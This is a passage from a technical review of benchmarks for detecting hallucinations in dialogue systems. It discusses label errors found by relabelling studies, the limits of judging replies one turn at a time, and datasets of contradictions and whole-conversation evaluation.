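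The choice of model made little difference to VISTA's scores on AIS and FADE. Across the eight models, scores ranged from 58.6% to 64.4% on AIS and from 62.4% to 66.0% on FADE, compared with 72.0% to 87.2% on BEGIN. Mistral 7B, one of the smallest models, had the best score on FADE. If poor judging were the main problem, stronger models should have scored higher.

Mismatched rules probably explain much of the result on FADE, whose "clean" replies can contain opinions or unsupported facts. The low scores on AIS are harder to explain, because GPT-5 did far better on BEGIN, which uses the same definition of attribution.

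### Newer judges and the choice of prompt

Newer models have superseded all eight judges, but few scores for the newer models on these benchmarks have been published. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) covers more recent judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on other data. In the same paper, changing the prompt raised GPT-5 mini's kappa on one set of texts from 0.19 to 0.63 and cut its errors from 119 to 56. With the worse prompt, 117 of the 119 errors were false positives.

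A prompt can also change what counts as an error. Ali and colleagues' prompt for FaithDial allows conversational filler with no factual content and gives the judge a reference reply for comparison. A reply such as "Sounds good" passes under those instructions but fails if generic replies count as unsupported. Two single-verdict scores on FaithDial may therefore measure different things, even with the same model and replies.

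### Relabelling 227 replies

Lewis and colleagues also had three linguistics undergraduates relabel part of the data. The sample had 40 conversations each from AIS, BEGIN and FADE and 20 from FaithDial, 227 replies in all. The language model DeepSeek-V3 split the replies into claims. The students could edit, delete or add claims before giving each one a VISTA label, and the final set had 888 claims.

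Krippendorff's alpha was 0.832, but this covers only claims that the students' lists had in common, so it leaves out disagreements about what a reply claims. The lists of any two students overlapped by about 75% on average.

| Label | Claims | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 418 | 47.1 |
| Out of scope | 227 | 25.6 |
| Lacking evidence | 213 | 24.0 |
| Abstention | 22 | 2.5 |
| Contradicted | 8 | 0.9 |

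Of the 470 claims that weren't verified, 249 were opinions, personal remarks or admissions of ignorance. More than half of the claims that would be labelled unsupported in a two-label benchmark were therefore not factual errors.

The next table compares the students' verdicts on whole replies with the original labels.

| | Students: supported | Students: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| **Original label: supported** | 30 | 52 |
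| **Original label: unsupported** | 8 | 137 |

The verdicts differ for 60 of the 227 replies (26.4%). The students rejected 52 of the 82 replies that had originally passed, but accepted only 8 of the 145 that had originally failed. Of those 8, six could be read as supported once the students took the conversation into account, and two had garbled wording.

Among the 52 newly rejected replies, 34 contained facts that the evidence contradicted or didn't support. The other 18 were mainly opinions or expressions of uncertainty. Lewis and colleagues count all 52 as errors in the original annotation, but accepting an unsupported opinion is an error only under rules like FaithDial's and BEGIN's, not under FADE's.

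Some of the 34 may also be unaltered replies from FADE. The published counts combine all four benchmarks, so they don't show how many. AIS and BEGIN supplied one reply per conversation, or 80 in total, so the other 147 came from FaithDial and FADE.

Lewis and colleagues chose 40 of the 140 conversations because DeepSeek had found abstentions or contradictions in them, so the 26.4% is not an estimate of the error rate in the full benchmarks. They also trained the students themselves, and one of them sorted the 60 disagreements into categories.

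Splitting replies into claims may have made the students stricter. In one of VISTA's worked examples, the wizard recommends *Finding Nemo*, and one of the resulting claims is that the wizard is recommending a Pixar film. No encyclopedia could support that claim. Someone judging the whole reply might not think of it as a claim, but once it is listed, it needs a label, and any label other than "verified" makes the reply fail.

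### Label errors in other studies

A separate check of BEGIN also found many labelling errors. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) re-examined 160 replies from the first release of BEGIN, as packaged in the *TRUE* collection. The combined verdict of GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 differed from the original label for 34.4% of the replies. Two of the paper's authors then judged the disputed replies without seeing the original label or the models' verdict.

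These experts overturned about 34 of the 160 labels (21.2%). They agreed with the models in roughly three of every five disputes. One overturned label was for the reply "She is the nominee in 2016". The original annotators had marked it unsupported, although the evidence describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016.

BEGIN had the highest error rate of the study's four datasets, and the lowest rate was 6.2%. Across all four, about 58% of the corrections changed a label from unsupported to supported. The students in the VISTA study mostly made the opposite change, so the two studies together don't show that annotators are generally too lenient or too strict.

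The experts agreed on 75.7% of the disputed items at first and on 93.2% after discussion. Most of the changes were to "inconsistent", because one expert had noticed a problem that the other had missed. Crowd workers were much less reliable, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.07, so collecting more untrained opinions wouldn't have fixed the labels.

Correcting the labels changed the ranking of the models. GPT-4's accuracy across the four datasets rose from 73% to 83%, while DeBERTa-v3, a small classifier trained on the original labels, fell from 76% to 73%. But the experts had rechecked only items on which GPT-4 and PaLM 2 together disagreed with the original label. Any correction therefore moved a label towards those two models' prediction, which helped their scores. Mistakes that the models shared with the original annotators stayed in the data.

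Seo and colleagues examined 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks, none of them among the five compared here. They found 6.7% mislabelled and another 9.1% ambiguous. After they corrected the mislabelled examples and removed the ambiguous ones, MiniCheck, a specialised fact-checker, dropped from second place to fifth among nine models.

Some of their ambiguous examples resemble disputes over dialogue replies. In one type, the claim gives a person's full name and the source doesn't, a difference that also divided the AIS raters and the experts. In another, the claim rounds a number, as the FineDialFact reply about the Stade de France does. Relabelling can't settle these cases until someone decides how strict the rule should be.

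### What a low score can mean

The 227 relabelled replies show how much the labels can affect a score. A judge that always agreed with the students would match only 167 of the original labels, an accuracy of 73.6%. A program that rejected every reply would score 63.9% on the original labels and 83.3% on the students' labels.

GPT-5 with VISTA matched the students on 92.5% of the replies, or 21 more than that program. This is good evidence that GPT-5 can apply VISTA's rule, but weaker evidence that VISTA is better than other methods, because the students worked with the same five labels and with claims that a model had drafted.

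GPT-5 was less reliable at explaining why a claim failed. It labelled 28 claims as contradicted, but the students agreed on only 6. Of the 213 claims the students said lacked evidence, it marked 41 as verified. A developer could reasonably use its verdicts to find replies that need attention, but shouldn't rely on its count of contradictions.

When a benchmark's annotations leave out an error, a judge loses credit for finding it but not for overlooking it. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, found that an existing set of annotations often left errors out. They had a language model suggest further errors and people decide which were real. On 150 examples that two people checked, Cohen's kappa was 0.73.

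GPT-5's 60.2% on AIS could therefore reflect poor judging, wrong labels or a stricter rule than the AIS raters applied. To separate these causes, researchers would have to decide how to treat opinions, questions and admissions of ignorance, then have people re-judge the replies on which GPT-5 and the label disagree, without seeing either verdict. They would also need to recheck a random sample of the replies on which the two agree, since both could be wrong.

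## Why replies are judged one turn at a time, and what that misses

Relabelling can correct the verdict on a reply, but some faults appear only across several replies. A system may contradict what it told the user two turns earlier, or repeat its own mistake. All five benchmarks use turn-level evaluation, which judges each reply without checking it against the system's other replies.

### Three uses of the history

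The conversation history can help a reader interpret a reply, for instance by showing who "he" is. It can serve as evidence if the reply repeats something an earlier turn established. It can also contain commitments that later replies shouldn't contradict. For example, a system that has told a user that a museum closes on Mondays shouldn't then suggest a Monday visit.

The five benchmarks use the history almost entirely for interpretation.

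| | Interpretation | Evidence | Commitments | What the annotators saw | Which replies have labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AIS** | Yes | No | No | The earlier turns and the reply, then the source | One per conversation |
| **BEGIN** | Yes, from one turn | No | No | The evidence, the previous turn and the reply | One per conversation |
| **FaithDial** | Yes | No | No label, though editors kept the dialogue coherent | The dialogue, with evidence for each wizard turn | Every wizard reply |
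| **DialFact** | Yes | No | No | The conversation, the reply and candidate evidence | New replies added to existing conversations |
| **FADE** | Yes, for detectors | No | Partly, in examples with altered histories | A program assigned most labels | Sometimes several per conversation |

BEGIN is the most restrictive because its annotators saw only the previous turn. That turn usually belongs to the other speaker, so they rarely saw anything the system's side had already said, and would usually have missed a self-contradiction even if the instructions had asked them to look for one.

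AIS raters saw more of the conversation, but only to work out what the reply meant. In one version of Rashkin and colleagues' George Harrison example, the system dates "Wonderwall Music" to July 2006 instead of November 1968. The user asks how old he was when it came out, and the system answers "25 years old". Given a source with the correct dates, the second answer is attributable, because its explicature (the reply rewritten to make sense alone) doesn't include the wrong date. But a user who believed both answers would conclude that Harrison was born around 1981.

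### Why benchmarks label single replies

Replies are judged one turn at a time partly because of how the corpora store evidence. Wizard of Wikipedia (WoW) attaches a sentence to each wizard turn, and FaithDial defines faithfulness only in relation to the evidence for the current turn. A sentence that supported the wizard's second reply is no longer available when annotators judge the fourth.

Single replies also take less work to label. Checking ten replies against their own evidence takes ten comparisons, and checking every reply against all the earlier ones takes another 45. Distant turns are also harder to compare. Sato, Akama and colleagues (2024) report in *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems* that annotation costs rose steeply with the distance between the two turns workers had to compare. They therefore used 3,250 conversations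 in which the final question concerned the turn just before it, 1,000 with a distance of three turns and only 100 with a distance of five.

Taking each reply from a separate conversation also simplifies the statistics, because the replies are then close to independent observations. Replies from the same conversation share topics, speakers and evidence, so 500 replies from 100 conversations provide less information about how a system performs in general than 500 replies from 500 conversations.

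Another cause is that researchers usually have systems reply to turns that people wrote. For BEGIN, Dziri and colleagues gave each system the evidence and one previous turn from a human conversation. The system never had to continue from its own words, so its earlier errors could not affect the reply. Luo and colleagues describe HalluDial as a dialogue-level benchmark, but each sample is also a single reply to a human-written history, taken from FaithDial.

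FaithDial is a partial exception, because it labels every wizard reply and its editors kept each dialogue coherent. FADE is another, because the history-corrupted examples from Das and colleagues give a detector a dialogue history that contains mistakes. But a program inserted those mistakes, so the examples don't show how a real system reacts to its own mistakes.

### What a single verdict leaves out

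Two faithful replies can contradict each other. Suppose a search engine finds an article that gives the length of the Nile as 6,650 kilometres, and two turns later finds another that gives 6,853. A system that repeats each figure is judged faithful both times, even if it never explains the difference to the user.

Turn-level labels also don't show when one error leads to another. If a system misdates *Dracula* to 1797, it may later say that the book came out before *Frankenstein* (1818). The labels record two separate errors, although correcting the first would probably have prevented the second.

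Scoring each reply separately gives no credit for corrections. A system that attributes *Dracula* to Mary Shelley and then corrects itself to Bram Stoker has one failed reply and one good one. A system that changes its answer from Stoker to Shelley gets the same result, even though its user ends up with the wrong author. A strict AIS rater might also reject the correction if it includes "I was wrong earlier", because no encyclopedia supports that statement.

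A reply can also depend on something established earlier in the conversation. Lewis and colleagues give an example from FaithDial in which the wizard says Elvis Presley was called the king of rock and roll. In a later turn, the wizard compares that title with Michael Jackson's title, the king of pop. The evidence for the later turn covers only Jackson, so the part about Elvis looks unsupported unless the checker takes the earlier turn into account.

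Lewis and colleagues also discuss a reply about the Chainsmokers in which the wizard credits "the EDM-pop duo" with a breakthrough song in 2014. The wizard had named the duo in its previous turn, and the evidence confirms the rest, but the original label was "unsupported". They suspect that the annotator couldn't tell who the duo were. But FaithDial's workers saw the dialogue, and the evidence also names the Chainsmokers, so this may be an ordinary labelling mistake.

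### From replies to whole conversations

A high score per reply can correspond to a much lower score per conversation. Dziri and colleagues found that 94.4% of a sample of FaithDial's edited replies were faithful, and the dataset has about 4.5 wizard replies per conversation. If errors were independent, the share of conversations without any would be

0.944^4.5 ≈ 0.77

so about 23% of conversations would contain at least one hallucination. For the best FaithDial-trained system in the 2022 human evaluation, which hallucinated in 19.9% of its replies, the same calculation leaves only 37% of conversations free of errors.

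Errors may not be independent, because a careless FaithDial editor or a topic with confusing evidence could concentrate them in a few conversations. The share of error-free conversations could range from about 75%, if no conversation had more than one error, to 94.4%, if every error fell in conversations where every reply was wrong. The estimate of 77% is near the bottom of that range, so it could be much too low if errors are clustered.

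In a live system, errors can also cause further errors. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) studies models that receive a task over several turns and traces roughly 70% to 90% of their multi-turn errors to earlier replies that were wrong or misleading.

This kind of spread doesn't necessarily change the share of clean conversations. Suppose a system has a 5.6% chance of an error on each turn until it makes its first one. About 77% of its conversations will be clean however quickly errors spread, because they can't spread until one has occurred. The speed of spread affects only the number of errors in the other 23%. A benchmark that places each reply after a clean human history can at best estimate the chance of a first error, and can't measure what happens after it.

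### Datasets of contradictions

Researchers began collecting contradictions between turns before any of the five benchmarks appeared. DNLI, from 2019, covers little beyond the personal facts of assigned characters, and its labels come partly from automatic rules.

In *I like fish, especially dolphins*, Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020) built DECODE to cover whole conversations. Given the turns u₀, …, uₙ, a detector must decide whether uₙ contradicts any earlier turn and, ideally, identify which ones. Crowd workers continued existing conversations, some of them from WoW, so that the last turn contradicted an earlier one. In one conversation, a speaker calls a meal of Brussels sprouts and liver disgusting and later says it sounds delicious.

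The workers wrote 17,713 contradictory dialogues. Three other people checked the 4,121 that were reserved for development and testing. Nie and colleagues also added an equal number of dialogues without contradictions. A separate test set has 764 conversations between people and chatbots, half of which end with the chatbot contradicting itself. One chatbot says it is a stay-at-home mom and, when asked how many children it has, answers that it doesn't have any yet.

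Nie and colleagues compared two ways of using the history. One gives a classifier the whole conversation at once. The other pairs the last turn with each earlier turn by the same speaker and keeps the highest score:

P(contradiction) = max over i of f(uᵢ, uₙ)

where f is the classifier's probability that the two turns conflict. The pairwise method coped better with the chatbot conversations, and it also identifies the conflicting turn. But it ignores the other speaker, whose words may be necessary to understand the reply. *CDConv*, a dataset of 12,000 Chinese conversations, includes such a case. In *CDConv* (2022), a chatbot's answer amounts to "I dislike noodles", but only the user's question reveals that the subject is noodles.

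DECODE's definition of contradiction also makes no exception for corrections, which is a drawback for factual dialogue. Under a literal reading, a system that corrects its earlier answer from Mary Shelley to Bram Stoker contradicts itself.

Most of DECODE's contradictions are deliberate, and Sato and colleagues found that the accidental ones dialogue systems produce are different. They took human conversations that each ended in a follow-up question and had eight systems answer the question. In one conversation, a speaker has hurt a toe doing ballet, and the other asks how often they practise. One system, answering as the injured speaker, replies that it doesn't do ballet and was only watching a performance.

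Three workers judged each reply. The final dataset has 10,503 contradictory replies, in which at least two workers saw a contradiction, and 17,271 consistent ones, in which none did, so a reply that only one worker found contradictory belongs to neither group. The eight systems should have produced 34,800 replies, so the dataset leaves out about a fifth of them, probably including the most debatable.

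Agreement was still modest, with a Fleiss' kappa between 0.41 and 0.47. When one worker saw a contradiction in a human-written DECODE reply, the other two agreed 78.4% of the time, compared with 30.4% for the systems' replies. The systems' replies were often ambiguous. In one example, a speaker reports a promising interview, and the system, continuing as that speaker, says it must have gone well because the company called back "to set up an interview". This is a contradiction unless the company wanted a second interview.

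The systems also contradicted themselves within a single reply, which didn't happen in any of 200 contradictory replies sampled from DECODE. In one reply, the speaker claims to have visited a place, then says it is in a country they have never been to. Sato and colleagues found that detectors trained on human-written contradictions had limited accuracy on the systems' replies. Similarly, training a detector on FADE's planted errors prepares it poorly for natural ones.

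Even in this dataset, people wrote the earlier turns, so a system that denies doing ballet is contradicting the person whose part it has taken over rather than anything it said itself.

### Does a checker need the history?

The evidence from the VISTA study is mixed. Lewis and colleagues tested VISTA on FaithDial with DeepSeek-V3 as the model, separately removing its memory of claims from earlier turns and its use of the conversation to extract claims.

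| Version of VISTA | Accuracy on FaithDial (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete | 81.70 |
| Without remembered claims | 81.74 |
| Without the conversation when extracting claims | 77.24 |

Removing the remembered claims improved the total by one reply out of 2,229. Removing the conversation from claim extraction lowered it by about 4.5 points, or roughly 100 replies. On this dataset, then, the conversation history helped the model interpret replies but not decide whether they were supported.

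To test contradiction detection, Lewis and colleagues sampled 250 contradictory and 250 consistent replies from Sato and colleagues' dataset, because they found no data with both conversations and retrieved evidence. The table gives F1 (%) for detecting contradictions. Flagging every reply as contradictory would score 66.7%.

| Model | VISTA | VISTA plus full history | The same, without remembered claims | Plain judge |
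|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.9 | 86.1 | 85.1 | 89.1 |
| GPT-4o | 72.7 | 82.0 | 76.2 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.6 | 74.6 | 69.9 | 71.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.6 | 72.7 | 50.0 | 65.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 42.7 | 19.1 | 67.0 |

Giving GPT-5 the full conversation when it checked claims raised the share of contradictions it found from 15.2% to 86.4%. Lewis and colleagues explain that contradictory claims can look compatible outside the conversation. One claim might be that the assistant has a brother in the city, and another that the brother lives elsewhere. Alone, the claims could refer to two brothers, but in the conversation they clearly refer to one.

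Another weakness in VISTA's memory may have contributed. It keeps verified claims and personal or subjective ones, and discards claims that lack evidence. The test conversations came without evidence documents, so the model may have discarded some of the statements that later replies contradicted. The same rule would cause trouble in grounded dialogue if a system invented a date in one turn and a different date in a later one, because VISTA might have no record of the first.

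Keeping personal claims creates the opposite problem. VISTA's instructions allow earlier claims to count as support, so if a wizard says without evidence that it is an engineer, that statement could help verify the same claim a few turns later.

With GPT-5, the plain judge, which reads the conversation and gives a verdict, beat every version of VISTA. The remembered claims made a difference of only one point for GPT-5, but more than 20 points for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama. A list of earlier claims may therefore help mainly models that have trouble finding the relevant turn on their own. Llama's score of 67.0 as a plain judge is misleading because Llama flagged nearly everything. By accuracy, VISTA with the full history beat the plain judge for four of the five models.

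These results don't show that history matters for contradictions but not for support, because FaithDial's labels can hardly reflect support from earlier turns. Its annotators compared each reply with that turn's evidence. Under this rule, the remark about Elvis should count as unsupported, so a checker that correctly uses the earlier turn to accept it loses a point.

Better labels might not change the FaithDial result much, though. When students relabelled 227 replies for the VISTA study, only six of the 145 that had originally failed passed because of the conversation, which clarified what the reply referred to. Six may be an underestimate, because the annotation form asked how each claim related to the document. But the conversations are short and each turn comes with its own evidence, so wizards seldom had to rely on earlier turns for facts. The result is good evidence that remembered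 claims don't help on FaithDial as labelled, but weak evidence about longer conversations.

Running VISTA on one FaithDial dialogue takes between ten seconds and three minutes, depending on the model. It has to process the turns in order, and a claim it wrongly verifies early on can become support for later claims.

### Benchmarks for whole conversations

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) built *DiaHalu* by having two copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 talk to each other for six to ten rounds, producing 1,103 dialogues. Some are about facts, and others involve booking services, casual chat or mathematics. In the factual and booking dialogues, the researchers rewrote lines on the user's side that didn't sound human and had the models regenerate the rest.

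Experienced researchers then labelled each dialogue as a whole and recorded where the errors were. They looked for false statements, faulty reasoning, irrelevance, excessive trust in what the other speaker had said, and incoherence, including self-contradiction. Their agreement reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.88, but only after long discussions. Chen and colleagues list these discussions and the fees for the models among the project's main costs.

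Errors turned up in 43.2% of the dialogues. GPT-4 reached an F1 of 50.1% at detecting these dialogues because it missed more than 60% of them. Flagging every dialogue would have scored an F1 of about 60%. Current models may do much better.

DiaHalu also contains some evidence that errors lead to more errors. In dialogues with at least one error, the most common pattern from the second round onwards was an error in both the current round and an earlier one, and this pattern became more common as the dialogue continued. Part of this increase is automatic, since every round after the first error has an error before it. A difficult topic could also cause errors throughout a dialogue without one error leading to another.

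*Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (2026) tests a detector on DiaHalu's 210 booking and travel dialogues. The detector builds a database from the text of each dialogue and has Gemini 2.5 Flash query it, so it checks later turns against facts from the conversation itself.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models in conversations that contain their own earlier answers. It has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model plays the user and asks follow-up questions, for three turns in all. The tested model has to cite a source for each factual claim, except in the programming questions. A judge based on GPT-5 mini picks out claims, searches for the sources and reads their full text, including PDFs. A claim fails if the source doesn't exist or doesn't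 support it.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it. The rates for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning were 53.8% and 38.2%. Newer models have replaced both.

Checking this kind of answer takes people a long time. Two postgraduates needed about ten hours to extract and check just over 120 claims from ten answers, or about five minutes per claim. AIS raters, who were given the source, eventually averaged 73 seconds for an entire reply. When deciding whether a source supported a claim, the automatic judge agreed with the postgraduates' consensus 87.9% of the time, while the two postgraduates agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. The judge's searches cost about $0.11 for ten answers, plus the fees for GPT-5 mini.

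Hallucination rates rose over the three turns on questions that required citations. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own mistakes. They found that 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in first answers reappeared later. But follow-up questions may also be harder than opening ones. Asking the same follow-up after a corrected first answer would separate the two explanations. In programming conversations, the rate fell, apparently because users moved from broad requests to narrow ones, such as fixing a single function.

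HalluHard includes a model's own earlier errors in the conversation history, but its judge checks claims against sources, not against the model's previous answers. The table shows how it differs from the other datasets.

| Dataset | Who wrote the earlier turns | Compared with earlier turns | Compared with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DECODE, main set | People | Yes | No |
| DECODE, chatbot set | People and chatbots | Yes | No |
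| Sato and colleagues | People | Yes | No |
| DiaHalu | Language models, with some human edits | Yes | Annotators judged truth, without a fixed source for each turn |
| HalluHard | Language models, after the opening question | No | Yes, with the sources cited |

Two other benchmarks cover parts of the same problem. *MM-Snowball* (2026) reports accuracy at each of six turns in adversarial conversations about images, which shows where a model starts to fail. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) builds its tasks around six causes of failure that reviewers identified in real chatbot conversations, without reusing what the users wrote. It excludes hallucinated and unsupported claims on the grounds that they aren't mainly failures to keep track of a conversation. That is reasonable for a benchmark about following instructions, but it leaves out cases where a system loses track of its own facts.
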